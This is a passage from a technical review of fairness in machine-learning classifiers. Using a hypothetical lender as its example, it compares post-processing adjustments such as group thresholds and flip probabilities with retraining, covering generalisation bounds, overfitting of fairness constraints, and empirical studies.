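2. Use the other half to fit flip probabilities to that model's decisions, again keeping the measured gap below a small tolerance.

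With two groups, the second step fits four numbers. The first step may choose from a very large class of models. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, V, measures its complexity. V is the size of the largest set of records for which the class contains a model that produces each possible pattern of yes-or-no decisions. It is 1 for a single threshold on a score and 101 for linear rules with 100 features.

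Let n be the total number of records and P the share of the population in the rarest cell. Each theorem includes a constant C that it does not specify. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true gap after each step is at most:

- after constrained training, the tolerance plus C × √((V + ln(1/δ))/(nP))
- after the correction, C × √(ln(1/δ)/(nP))

V appears only in the first bound. For linear rules with 100 features and 10,000 records in the rarest cell, the square root is 0.10 after training and 0.02 after the correction. For a class with V in the tens of thousands, the square root after the correction is still 0.02, but after training it exceeds 1, so the first bound guarantees nothing.

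An upper bound may be too pessimistic, so Woodworth and colleagues also constructed an example in which constrained training goes wrong. In rough outline, suppose 100 of the 10,000 training records belong to repayers in group B. One candidate model misclassifies 4% of people in every cell, so it has no fairness gap. Each of a thousand other candidates wrongly refuses 4% of B's repayers and makes no other mistakes, so its true gap is 0.04.

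Each of these thousand candidates has a 0.96^100, or 1.7%, chance of making no mistakes on the 100 repayers, so about 17 of them will look perfect. The fair candidate makes about 400 mistakes on the training records, so training chooses one of the 17 instead. The fairness constraint doesn't prevent this, because a model that makes no mistakes on the training records has no gap on them. With a million candidates, even some that wrongly refuse 9% of B's repayers would look perfect.

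In general, the example's true gap is at least 3 ln((M − 1)/5)/(4nP) with probability at least one half, where M is the number of candidates and n is the number of training records. The example therefore confirms that the gap can grow with complexity, but it does not show that the upper bound is tight, because its gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the upper bound shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

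Fresh records reveal the problem, because the model's luck on the earlier records does not carry over. The chosen model would wrongly refuse about 4 of another 100 repayers from group B. The correction can then reduce the gap, and it has little room to overfit because it learns only four numbers.

The first step still limits the loss of accuracy from the correction, which can otherwise be severe. Woodworth and colleagues prove that if a model has a gap of α, flipping can remove the gap while raising the overall error rate by at most α. The proof gives every group the lower of the two true positive rates and the higher of the two false positive rates. For the invented lender, this means moving to (0.20, 0.60), which raises the error rate by 7 percentage points, well below the limit of 20.

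The procedure is more useful as a theoretical standard than as a practical method. Woodworth and colleagues note that finding the best model in the first step is computationally intractable for almost any interesting class of models. But the second step is easy to compute, and a lender can repeat it as new records arrive.

### How many records the guarantee needs

Woodworth and colleagues also calculated how many records are enough to detect a gap. Their test measures the gap on a sample and raises an alarm if it exceeds α/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test clears a model that has no gap and catches one whose gap is α or more, provided that

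n > 16 ln(32/δ)/(α²P).

For a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 10,300 records in the rarest cell. The lender needs about 41,000 records in total if that cell holds 25% of people, and about a million if it holds 1%. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples each figure.

These figures are for the worst case, in which the rarest cell receives only half as many records as expected, the rates have the largest possible variance, and all the possible errors occur separately. The normal approximation gives about 1,000 records per cell for the same test, a tenth as many. A lender planning an audit could reasonably start from the smaller figure, but would still need about 100,000 records in total if the rarest cell held 1% of people.

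The number of records needed to guarantee a corrected gap of at most α also grows in proportion to 1/(α²P), so correcting a gap takes no more data than testing for one, apart from constants. Woodworth and colleagues argue that the dependence on the rarest cell is unavoidable, and see it as a reason to collect more records from minority groups.

A lender can use a bound of this kind to set a safety margin, as Hou and Zhang's method does. To keep the true gap below α, the method requires the gap in the fitting records to be below α − ε, where ε bounds the sampling error. This guarantee holds for any population and for a finite sample, whereas the earlier methods in their comparison guarantee the target only in the limit of very large samples. The same ε works for every base model because the method's rules have a VC dimension of at most 2.

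Hou and Zhang's formula for ε is far too cautious to use as written. For equal opportunity at δ = 0.05, the lender would need over 14 million repayers in each group to bring ε down to 0.1. Hou and Zhang say they did not look for the tightest value. When the lender only sets a threshold for each group, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound can replace their formula and gives the ε of 0.17 calculated above. To guarantee a true gap of at most 0.20, the lender would then have to bring the gap in its records down to 0.03.

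Hou and Zhang prove that if the target α is small compared with the sampling error, any method guaranteed to meet it must lose substantial accuracy in some populations. With too few records, refusing everybody may be one of the few options certain to meet the target, because it leaves no gap.

Thresholds are also hard to estimate for rare groups. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) studies the formula that Sakata and Fukuchi use for demographic parity, in which a group's threshold depends on its share of the population. For a fixed correction t, the number of records that guarantees a given precision grows with the inverse fourth power of that share. With the earlier value of t = 0.04, about 5,300 records are enough to estimate B's threshold to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. If B's share were half as large,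 the number would be about 84,000.

This too is a worst case, and an error in the threshold matters little if few people score near the threshold. The result also assumes that t is fixed in advance, but a program usually sets t from the data. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a bound may hold for all values of t at once, because the thresholds form a simple family.

### Several classes and more flexible adjustments

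More parameters must be learned when there are more than two possible decisions. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025) learn one multiplier for each fairness constraint in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*. Each multiplier increases the loss assigned to decisions that would widen a gap, and the rule then favours the class with the lowest total loss. Each equality needs an upper and a lower limit, so K groups and c classes give 2Kc constraints for demographic parity and 2Kc² for equalised odds. That is 8 and 16 constraints with two groups and two classes, and 40 and 160 with five groups and four classes.

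Their bound on the total violation has two parts. One is the error left by the search for the multipliers, which more computation and records can reduce. These records need no outcomes, so a lender could use applicants whose repayment it never observed. The other is the error in the estimated constraints, which may depend on models of each person's outcome and group. If the lender knows everyone's group, demographic parity needs only the groups' population shares, which are easy to estimate.

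*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) gives a bound on the fairness violation due to sampling error that grows with the number of classes. For N records, c classes and K groups, the bound is of the order of √((cK ln c + ln(K/δ))/N), divided by the group's share of the population, and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With two groups and δ = 0.05, going from two classes to ten requires about eight times as many records for the same bound.

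*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* gives bounds for in-processing and post-processing, with a contrast similar to the one in Woodworth and colleagues' result. Only the in-processing bound grows directly with the complexity of the model. The post-processing bound includes the errors of the score and of an auxiliary model that predicts each person's group, since the method does not use actual group membership when it makes decisions. Complexity can therefore still weaken the post-processing guarantee indirectly, if those models have overfitted and estimate the probabilities badly. The sampling term also grows as the rule becomes less random, so the guarantee is weaker for the nearly deterministic rules that most organisations would want.

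The number of parameters can also grow with the number of organisations involved. *FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Its optimal rule has multipliers for gaps across the whole network and others for gaps within each organisation. For demographic parity with two groups, two classes and ten hospitals, there are 88 multipliers, of which 80 each concern only one hospital's patients.

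Some adjustments learn a whole function instead of a fixed list of numbers. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) learns a function to adjust numerical predictions. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of records, compared with n^(−1/2) for a threshold. Making the error ten times smaller takes about 1,000 times as many records, instead of 100 times as many. The paper proves that no method can improve on the n^(−1/3) rate for its problem. Post-processing therefore has a low risk of overfitting only when the adjustment is simple.

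### Conditions behind the guarantee

All of these bounds require the fitting records to be independent of the base model. Woodworth and colleagues set aside half their data for this reason, Hou and Zhang treat the base model as fixed before the fitting records arrive, and the proof in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (2021) relies on learning the thresholds from a fresh sample. Narla's thresholds, though few, were fitted on records that were not independent of the base model, which is why they widened the gap they were meant to close.

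The records must also match the applicants and scores to which the lender will apply the rule, and they may stop matching after a recession or after the vendor retrains its model. Selection is a problem even if nothing changes, because lenders seldom learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. If the hypothetical lender had records only of people it approved, the true positive rate would appear to be 100% in both groups. The real gap of 0.20 would be hidden, and more records of the same kind would not reveal it.

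Errors in the recorded outcomes cause a similar problem. Suppose that 40 of the 200 recorded defaulters in group B had actually repaid, but a debt collector reported them wrongly. If the lender approves 10 of these 40 at its new threshold, B's true positive rate is 170/240, or 0.71, while its records show 0.80. The bounds limit only the difference between the records and future data with the same errors, so they do not cover the difference between recorded and actual repayment.

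A model can have a small fairness gap on new data and still make poor decisions. If the base model has overfitted so badly that its scores are nearly random, thresholds can still equalise its error rates, and the guarantee on the gap is as strong as it would be for an excellent model. Woodworth and colleagues' bound on the corrected model's error rate still contains V, because the correction cannot recover information that the base model failed to learn.

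## What a small adjustment costs in accuracy compared with retraining

A threshold or a flip probability can depend only on the model's output and the applicant's group. If two members of group B both score 0.45, the lender gives them the same chance of a loan, even if one has held a job for ten years and the other is out of work. A retrained model could use such features to choose between them. An adjustment simple enough to avoid overfitting may therefore miss the most accurate classifier that meets the fairness criterion. The loss in accuracy depends mainly on how good the scores are.

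### When the score is already good enough

Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting a base model's scores can match the best fair classifier that uses every feature, provided each score is the person's true chance of the outcome given all the recorded features and the group. Statisticians call this score the Bayes optimal regressor. The adjusted rule uses only the score and the group, and the result holds for any weighting of mistakes and any fairness criterion that depends only on group, outcome and decision.

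The proof shows that the lender can match any rival's fair classifier using only scores, group membership and lotteries. Suppose the rival's classifier uses every feature and approves 30 of the 100 people in group B whose true chance of repaying is 0.45. The lender can approve 30 of those 100 by lottery. Either way, 13.5 of the approved people are expected to repay, because the score already contains all the information the features hold about repayment. If the lender does this at every score in both groups, it approves the same expected numbers of repayers and defaulters there as the rival, so it also matches the rival's error rates, fairness gap and costs. The lender's best rule is therefore at least as good as the rival's classifier.

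No real model returns the best possible score, so Hardt and colleagues also worked out how much accuracy is lost by using a worse one. They measure the gap between the two scores with the *conditional Kolmogorov distance*, d. This is the largest difference, across all cells and thresholds, between the share of people who pass on the lender's score and the share who would pass on the best possible score. A small d means that each group's ROC curve is close to the best one available. d can be small even when the scores are wrong about individuals, because errors within a cell can cancel out.

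If no mistake costs more than 1, the best equalised-odds rule based on the lender's score has an expected cost of at most

cost of the best fair classifier + 2√2 × d.

The same bound holds for equal opportunity. With d = 0.05, it allows up to 14 extra mistakes per 100 applicants, which is too high if all mistakes count equally. Suppose the best fair classifier has a false positive rate of 0.20 and a true positive rate of 0.80. Using its score, the lender can then give each group a false positive rate of at most 0.25 and a true positive rate of at least 0.75. It can also give both groups exactly 0.25 and 0.75, which adds at most 5 mistakes per 100 applicants.

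The lender can't calculate d, because it doesn't know the best possible score. Sampling error comes on top of the bound.

### When the correction can only return a constant

Woodworth and colleagues constructed a case in which a correction fails completely although an accurate fair classifier exists. Half of the applicants repay. Group membership matches the outcome with probability 1 − ε, where ε is any number between 0 and 1/4, so most repayers belong to one group and most defaulters to the other. One other feature, such as a record of paying bills on time, matches the outcome with probability 1 − 2ε and is independent of group membership given the outcome.

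With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 applicants in two new groups, C and D, the numbers are as follows.

| | Good payment record | Poor payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Group C | 360 of 370 repay (97%) | 90 of 130 repay (69%) |
| Group D | 40 of 130 repay (31%) | 10 of 370 repay (3%) |

A base model trained only to minimise mistakes approves everybody in C and refuses everybody in D. It makes 100 mistakes, and its true positive rate is 1 in C and 0 in D. The correction uses only each person's group and the model's decision. Since the decision here is determined by the group, the correction can only set one approval probability for C and one for D, and equalised odds requires the two to be equal. Whatever the common probability, the lender makes 500 mistakes in expectation, no better than tossing a coin.

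If the lender instead approved everyone with a good payment record, it would make 200 mistakes, and both groups would have a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20. As ε approaches zero, this classifier makes almost no mistakes, while the corrected classifier still gets half of its decisions wrong.

The theorem does not apply here because the base model returns decisions instead of probabilities. If the lender treats those decisions as scores of 0 and 1, their distance d from the true probabilities is 1, the largest possible value, so the bound gives no guarantee. With the four probabilities in the table, the lender could set a threshold of 0.8 for C and 0.2 for D, which would approve exactly the people with good payment records. A lender should therefore get probabilities from its vendor if it can. Models that minimise hinge loss, the usual choice for support vector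 machines, have the same problem because the best such model also gives only a yes or a no.

Correcting a base model can be less accurate than retraining even when the model outputs probabilities. In a second example, the base model minimises squared error but can use only one feature. The best single feature is group membership, so everyone in C gets a score of 0.9 and everyone in D gets 0.1. These scores are calibrated within groups but contain no information about who in each group will repay, so the correction again returns a constant. Its squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.16 for a model that uses the payment record. The original scores are the best possible with one feature, but far from the best possible without that restriction. Short scorecards and models with heavy penalties on their weights could have the same weakness. Excluding group membership from the base model would solve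 the problem in both examples, but in real data other features are often proxies for it.

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, training has to take fairness into account. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, reach a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. They prove that the best fair classifier trained on all the features is never worse than the best one obtained by flipping an unconstrained model's decisions. Flipping has to treat everyone in the same group who received the same decision alike, a constraint that in-processing doesn't have. Tang and Zhang note that their result is consistent with the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, which concerns scores.

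The best constrained model is usually intractable to find, so a real in-processing method may perform much worse than it does. In Tang and Zhang's tests with logistic regression, flipping left the smallest violation of equalised odds but did not have the lowest error.

### Unprocessing and the test of 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt argue that many of the comparisons in which researchers reported that their methods beat post-processing were unfair. The methods started from different base models, so a better result might only reflect a better model. The methods also left gaps of different sizes between groups, while post-processing usually had to close the gap completely.

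Suppose an ordinary model is 80% accurate with a gap of 0.30, and a model trained with a fairness penalty is 78% accurate with a gap of 0.05. Neither is better on both measures. Cruz and Hardt compare them using what they call *unprocessing*, which gives the second model new group-specific thresholds chosen to maximise accuracy regardless of the gap. If this raises its accuracy only to 79%, its scores are probably worse than the ordinary model's. Adjusting the ordinary model until its gap is also 0.05 should then give an accuracy above 78%.

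They tested this idea by training 11,000 models. They used four standard kinds of model (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression), alone and combined with five pre-processing and in-processing methods, which gave 20 algorithms. They trained each algorithm with 50 random settings, or 1,000 models in all, for each of 11 comparisons. Ten comparisons came from five prediction tasks on American census data, each run once with the four largest racial groups and once with only the two largest. The other used data from a survey of medical spending.

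In each comparison, they used 60% of the records for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing:

1. They unprocessed all 1,000 models on the validation records and picked the most accurate.
2. They adjusted that single model on the same records for a range of permitted gaps, using their linear program for equalised odds with a tolerance.
3. They compared the results on the test records with all 1,000 original models.

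At every size of gap, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within 95% confidence intervals, even though it had been chosen for accuracy alone.

Retraining for fairness still helped in some cases. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. These methods had evidently produced better scores, perhaps because some of them use much more computing time. A lender that wants the best result may therefore have to try fairness methods to find good scores, then adjust the best ones. If the lender buys its scores, it can't choose among 1,000 models, and nothing in the study suggests that adjusting a mediocre score beats training a better model.

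Cruz and Hardt suggest that their result agrees with the theorem because good models for tabular data (rows and columns) come close to the best possible score. The winning model on each of the five census tasks used gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples apparently did not arise in these data.

The evidence covers equalised odds on tabular data, with between 49,000 and 2.3 million records per dataset. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS and the German credit data because of errors in how those records were collected or coded. Their samples are large, so the study is a good guide for a bank with a long loan history but a poor one for a lender with 1,400 past applicants.

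The results depend on the choice of adjustment too. In tests by Angelozzi and Arcolezi, which also used tabular data, calibrated equalised odds gave the most variable results of the three post-processing methods.

### Corrections that use every feature

An organisation can keep its base model and still use more than the score. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, add a correction T that depends on all of a person's features x:

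new score = base score + T(x).

For classifiers, the addition happens before the scores become probabilities. T is chosen to minimise the average difference between the new and old predictions plus λ times a fairness penalty. The penalty can come from almost any in-processing method, and a larger λ gives fairness more weight.

For linear and logistic regression, among other models, the correction provably gives the same solution as retraining the model with the same penalty. In linear regression, for example, if the base model has the smallest squared error, any other linear model's squared error equals the base model's error plus the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. The base model's error is fixed, so minimising the other model's error is the same as minimising that difference. The correction therefore loses no accuracy compared with retraining.

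The proof does not cover neural networks, but experiments with them gave similar results. Adding a linear correction to a three-layer network gave about the same combinations of error and fairness as retraining the whole network, across three fairness criteria and several tabular datasets. On the Adult census records, retraining for a range of values of λ took 85 minutes with one in-processing method and 113 with another. The corresponding corrections took 12 and 15 minutes, including training the base model. *FRAPPÉ* also compares this correction with an earlier post-processing method that adjusts scores by group. The correction cut the average equalised-odds gap by a further 32% to 53% on four datasets, with little or no loss of accuracy.

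*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* describes a similar "fairness adjuster". It gives theoretical limits on how much worse such an adjuster can do than in-processing, and finds that the two perform almost identically in practice.

These methods avoid much of the accuracy loss but are less simple. A linear correction with 100 features has 101 parameters to learn, which weakens the argument that it has too few to overfit. The lender needs each applicant's features as well as the vendor's score, but no longer needs to know the applicant's group.

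Ţifrea and colleagues found that when few records listed the person's group, in-processing overfitted the fairness penalty, and post-processing overfitted less. Stopping the in-processing training early prevented the overfitting, but the model had not yet learned to predict well and barely beat a crude method that gives randomly chosen people the favourable decision. Post-processing kept both the fairness gap and the error low, because the base model could learn from all the records before the correction learned from the few with group labels.

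Combining the two approaches seldom adds much. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* reports experiments in which a model was trained with a fairness constraint until its gap fell to a set level, and its outputs were then adjusted. On two tabular datasets, the combination often did no better than one method alone.

### Images, text and language models

The results are more mixed for images and text, which Cruz and Hardt did not study. Sakata and Fukuchi also compared plain group thresholds with two in-processing methods, EPO and FairBiNN. The table shows the area of good combinations of accuracy and fairness that each method covered under demographic parity, so larger values are better.

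| Dataset | Group thresholds | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Adult (tabular) | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| COMPAS (tabular) | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Adjusting thresholds ranked first on Adult, second on CelebA, and last on UTKFace and COMPAS, though the COMPAS results varied so much between runs that the differences there could be due to chance. On a second measure, which penalises a method if some of its settings give poor combinations of accuracy and fairness, it did better than both in-processing methods on all four datasets. In-processing can give better results on some image datasets, but an organisation may have to train many models to find the settings that achieve them.

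Retraining for fairness does not always help with images. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) cites a medical imaging benchmark in which leading in-processing methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training. *Fairness Reprogramming* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) left an image classifier unchanged and added the same learned border or patch to every photograph. On CelebA, bias was 10.5% lower on one criterion and 36.5% lower on another than with a retraining method of similar accuracy. The pattern was learned from a set of photographs one hundredth the size of the training set. Because this small adjustment is made to the input, the result is only weak evidence about adjusting thresholds on a score.

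For text, *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) gives evidence in favour of retraining. The task was to detect toxic comments with PaLM 2, a Google language model. When the model answered yes or no to a prompt, its false positive rate was 89% higher for the Muslim group than for the Christian group. A classifier trained on the model's internal representations of the comments was more accurate, but its gap was larger, at 124%. On that classifier, in-processing generally gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than a *FRAPPÉ*-style correction.

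The in-processing method requires training, so it could not be used on the prompted model, which was used without further training. The correction reduced that model's gap without a severe loss of accuracy. Adding a request for fairness to the prompt was less effective.

Organisations that use a commercial language model through an online service often cannot retrain it. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) asked language models to estimate each person's outcome and group, then trained a small fair classifier on the estimates. On the Adult dataset, with two outcomes and two groups, this gave the classifier only four numbers per person. When the classifier could not see a person's actual group, leaving out the group estimates made the results worse in nearly all their tests.

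They also varied the number of training records while keeping the fairness algorithm the same. With fewer than about 1,000 records, the four numbers gave better results than either the 97 columns of the original table or the 4,096 numbers in a language model's internal representation. With more records, results from the four numbers stopped improving. The table's columns were the first to give better results, and the internal representation gave the best results with the most data.

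## Fitting and testing the adjustment on separate data

To keep the fitting records independent of the base model, the lender can divide its records into three sets:

1. Train the base model on the first set.
2. Score the second set with the finished model, and fit the thresholds or flip probabilities to those scores.
3. Apply the adjustment, unchanged, to the third set, and compute each group's true and false positive rates there.
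4. Put a bootstrap interval around each rate and around the difference between groups.
5. Repeat these steps over several random splits of the records.
6. Fix every random seed, including the one that the adjustment uses.
7. Keep measuring the gap after deployment.

A lender that buys its scores can skip the first step, provided the vendor did not train the model on the lender's own records. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) illustrates the first four steps, using 50% of the records for training, 20% for choosing a threshold and 30% for testing, and resampling only the test set. Software does not always encourage this separation. Delaney and colleagues designed OxonFair to enforce fairness on validation data to protect against overfitting, whereas Fairlearn's documented examples fit thresholds to the training records.

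To compute a bootstrap interval, the lender randomly draws records from the test set, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size. It recomputes the rates, repeats this 1,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Suppose 76 of 100 repayers in group B and 200 of 250 in group A pass in the test set. The intervals would be roughly 0.68 to 0.84 for B and 0.75 to 0.85 for A. The difference, B minus A, would be −0.04, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.06. The lender could rule out the original gap of 0.20, but not a gap of 0.10. It should report the difference with its sign, because an absolute gap cannot fall below zero, so it looks like a disparity even when chance explains it.

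Repeating the whole procedure on new splits shows how much the model and thresholds would change with different training records. The bootstrap doesn't show this because it keeps both fixed. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) trained four kinds of model on ten random splits of 2,754 mortgage records from Boston, using an in-processing method to reduce the gap in positive decisions between men and women. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20.1%, about twice that of any other model. On its best split, however, its gap was 6.7%, the smallest of the four. An organisation that reported only this split would present the model with the largest average gap as the fairest. Black and colleagues recommend that organisations document every analysis and register their fairness tests in advance.

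Narla fixed the seed of every base model but still got different results from identical runs, because Fairlearn's optimiser randomises some decisions using a separate seed. Fixing every seed makes a result repeatable, but the result may still depend on a favourable split of the data.

### Why scores on training records mislead

A flexible model's scores are much more accurate for the people in its training data than for anyone else. Suppose the lender's model gives every repayer in the training data a score of at least 0.8 and every defaulter at most 0.2. Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 then produces a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups. A program that tries to equalise error rates has no gap to correct and no basis for choosing between a threshold of 0.3 and one of 0.7. But many new applicants score between 0.3 and 0.7, and they would get a loan under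 the lower threshold and be refused under the higher one.

Demographic parity leads to a different mistake. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other repay, a threshold that separates repayers from defaulters perfectly still gives the groups different approval rates. To close the gap on the training records, the program has to set a threshold above 0.8, which refuses some repayers, or below 0.2, which approves some defaulters. A threshold of 0.85 might refuse only a few repayers in the training data but most new repayers, because their scores are less extreme.

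Random forests are especially prone to memorising their training records. The forest trained on Narla's student records fitted them perfectly, and another, trained on a survey of medical care, classified 99.6% of its training records correctly. Logistic regression with few features is much less able to memorise records, so its training scores are a better guide. A lender can check whether its model has memorised records by comparing the model's accuracy on training and held-out records.

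### Fairness constraints that failed on new data

Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues reported in *Debiasing classifiers* (2020) that fairness methods often fail on new data and can make a classifier less fair. They trained random forests on nine datasets and tested three methods: reweighting the training records, equalised-odds flipping, and NLinProg, their extension of flipping to other criteria. Each experiment used 100 splits into training and test records. On four datasets, no method reached the target level of fairness. On nearly all nine, the results varied widely, and on many splits the adjusted classifier was less fair than the original.

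Two of the three methods were post-processing, so the results are direct evidence against post-processing, but the study's design limits what they show. The study describes training and test sets but no separate set for fitting the flip probabilities, and a random forest's decisions on its training records are a poor basis for fitting them. In six of the nine experiments, the measure of success also differed from the aim of equalised-odds flipping. In five of those six, it was based on the share of negative decisions that are wrong, which equalised odds does not control. The four datasets on which every method fell short are all among these six. The mismatch does not explain why NLinProg also fell short, because NLinProg aimed at the measured criterion.

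Agrawal and colleagues attribute the failures to a trade-off in which a fairness constraint removes a systematic gap but makes the result vary more from sample to sample. They therefore suggest a partial adjustment, which multiplies each flip probability by a number between 0 and 1. For example, multiplying by 0.5 would reduce flip probabilities of 0.05 and 0.20 to 0.025 and 0.10. In 12 of 27 combinations of experiment and method, a partial adjustment produced a fairer classifier on new data than the full adjustment did.

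*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) tested only in-processing methods and left post-processing to future work. One task was to detect five conditions in chest X-rays equally well for men and women. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. With ordinary training, the average gap in AUC between men and women was 0.002 on the training images and 0.047 on the test images. Adding a penalty for violating equalised odds on the training images raised the test gap to 0.087. Applying the penalty to held-out images instead gave a test gap of 0.091.

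The test set contained only 234 X-rays, so chance may account for much of these differences. On about 45,000 validation images, the gap was 0.007 with ordinary training and between 0.005 and 0.011 with every penalty, which suggests the penalties did little. The face recognition experiment is more convincing. A change in training that favoured women reduced the accuracy gap from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points on new photographs of people in the training data. On photographs of people outside the training data, it increased the gap from 4.2 to 8.1 points.

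Cherepanova and colleagues suspect that the networks overfitted the held-out images too, and say that the penalties were poor substitutes for the measured gap. If they are right about the overfitting, held-out data offer little protection when a whole network is trained on them. A pair of thresholds is far less able to fit chance patterns.

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, examined MinDiff, a training penalty in Google's TensorFlow software that pushes the groups' scores for actual positives closer together. They used it to reduce the gap between blond men and blond women in how often a network failed to recognise their hair colour. The gap fell from 49 to 37 percentage points in a small network, but only from 42.5 to 41.6 in the largest, which had enough parameters to memorise its training photographs. A network that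 has memorised its training photographs shows no gap on them, so the penalty has almost nothing to correct. Laakom and colleagues later found fairness overfitting with several other training methods.

Veldanda and colleagues also used post-processing. For every network, they used validation data to choose group thresholds that kept the gap within 10 percentage points. The table gives the error on test photographs after this step.

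| Training before the thresholds | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.92% | 6.51% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff | 6.36% | 6.54% | 6.07% |
| MinDiff with flooding | 6.30% | 5.25% | 4.67% |

Thresholds on an ordinary network did at least as well as thresholds after MinDiff. Flooding, which stops the training loss from falling below a set level, made the larger networks clearly better. The comparison has no network with flooding but without MinDiff, so the improvement may come from flooding alone. These figures also show only how much the thresholds reduced accuracy, not whether the gap stayed within 10 points on the test photographs. If the validation set has the same mix as the whole dataset, it contains only about 180 blond men, so the gap could easily have exceeded the limit.

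*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) tested thresholds much as an organisation would use them, fitting them on one period and applying them to a later one. Its four problems were mental health outreach in Kansas, housing inspections in San Jose, school dropout in El Salvador and crowdfunding for American classrooms. In each, an organisation can help only a fixed number of cases. If it can help 100 people, the method might assign 75 places to one group and 25 to another to equalise true positive rates, then fill those places with the highest scorers from each group in the next period. The method carries forward the numbers of places rather than the thresholds because scores shift over time.

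The original models had disparities of 30% to 100% in true positive rates. The adjustment reduced these disparities in all four problems, and in most cases removed them, with almost no loss of accuracy. An in-processing method reduced them slightly in three problems and made them worse in the fourth. Lamba and colleagues point out that this method wasn't designed for selecting a fixed number of cases, so the comparison is weak evidence about in-processing in general. The loss of accuracy may be larger for a lender. When many more people need help than can receive it, an organisation can select more people from one group and fewer from another and still choose cases at equally high risk.

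### Narla's eight evaluations

In September 2026, Narla published tests of Fairlearn's threshold optimiser on eight tasks, using up to three kinds of base model for each. The optimiser set its thresholds using the training records. The table shows the gap in positive decisions on test records before and after the adjustment for demographic parity.

| Task and groups | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
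|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, COMPAS (race) | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.857 → 0.571 |
| Income, census (race) | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.302 → 0.373 |
| Passing the bar exam (race) | 0.329 → 0.011 | Not tested | 0.351 → 0.030 |
| Same data, prepared differently | 0.329 → 0.010 | 0.336 → 0.012 | 0.342 → 0.014 |
| Mathematics results (sex) | 0.212 → 0.010 | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.237 → 0.215 |
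| Use of medical care (race) | 0.069 → 0.013 | 0.089 → 0.253 | 0.092 → 0.013 |
| Consumer loans (income) | 0.018 → 0.019 | Not tested | 0.024 → 0.018 |
| Farm loans (type of business) | 0.005 → 0.016 | Not tested | 0.009 → 0.031 |

The adjustment narrowed 9 of the 14 gaps that were above 0.2 and widened 3 of the 4 that were below 0.05. Two of the eight tasks use the same law school records. Counting only one of them changes the 9 of 14 to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which is kept. When Narla adjusted for equalised odds instead, the gap in error rates narrowed in 15 of the 21 combinations of task and model. Three of the other six combinations used random forests.

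Narla then examined why five of the large gaps had widened. Four of these gaps were in the COMPAS and census data, where very small groups had determined the result. The COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single decision could change the Native American rate from 0 to 1. After Narla dropped groups with fewer than 30 test records, the adjustment narrowed the gap for all six models on these two datasets. For gradient boosting on the census data, the gap fell from 0.302 to 0.078 instead of rising to 0.373. With this change, 13 of the 14 large gaps narrowed, but this doesn't show whether the adjustment helped the smallest groups.

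The fifth exception was the random forest in the student data, whose gap fell to 0.007 when Narla chose the thresholds on a held-out quarter of the training records. In the medical data, thresholds chosen on held-out records reduced the forest's gap from 0.086 to 0.037, whereas the earlier thresholds had raised it to 0.253.

The medical result is stronger evidence than the student result. Narla used 20% of the COMPAS and census records for testing. If Narla used the same share for the medical and student data, the medical test set had about 3,200 people, while the student test set had 79 of the 395 students, or about 40 of each sex. With so few students, chance could easily move the gap by 0.2, so a measured gap of 0.007 does not show that the true gap is near zero.

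For logistic regression and gradient boosting, held-out thresholds also narrowed the gap on both datasets, but by less than training thresholds did. These models' training scores were probably accurate enough that having more records mattered more than having unseen ones. Narla tried held-out thresholds only on these two datasets, so it is unclear how often they would help on others.

The comparison also combines the effect of the fairness constraint with the effect of a new objective. The original models use the standard threshold, which suits ordinary accuracy, while the optimiser maximises balanced accuracy subject to the constraint. Balanced accuracy gives rare outcomes more weight, so the adjusted models predict them more often. In the consumer loan data, gradient boosting originally predicted that under 4% of borrowers would default. After the adjustment, it predicted default for about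 40% in every income group, twice the actual rate. Some of the accuracy losses that Narla reports, which reach 16 percentage points, must come from the change of objective.

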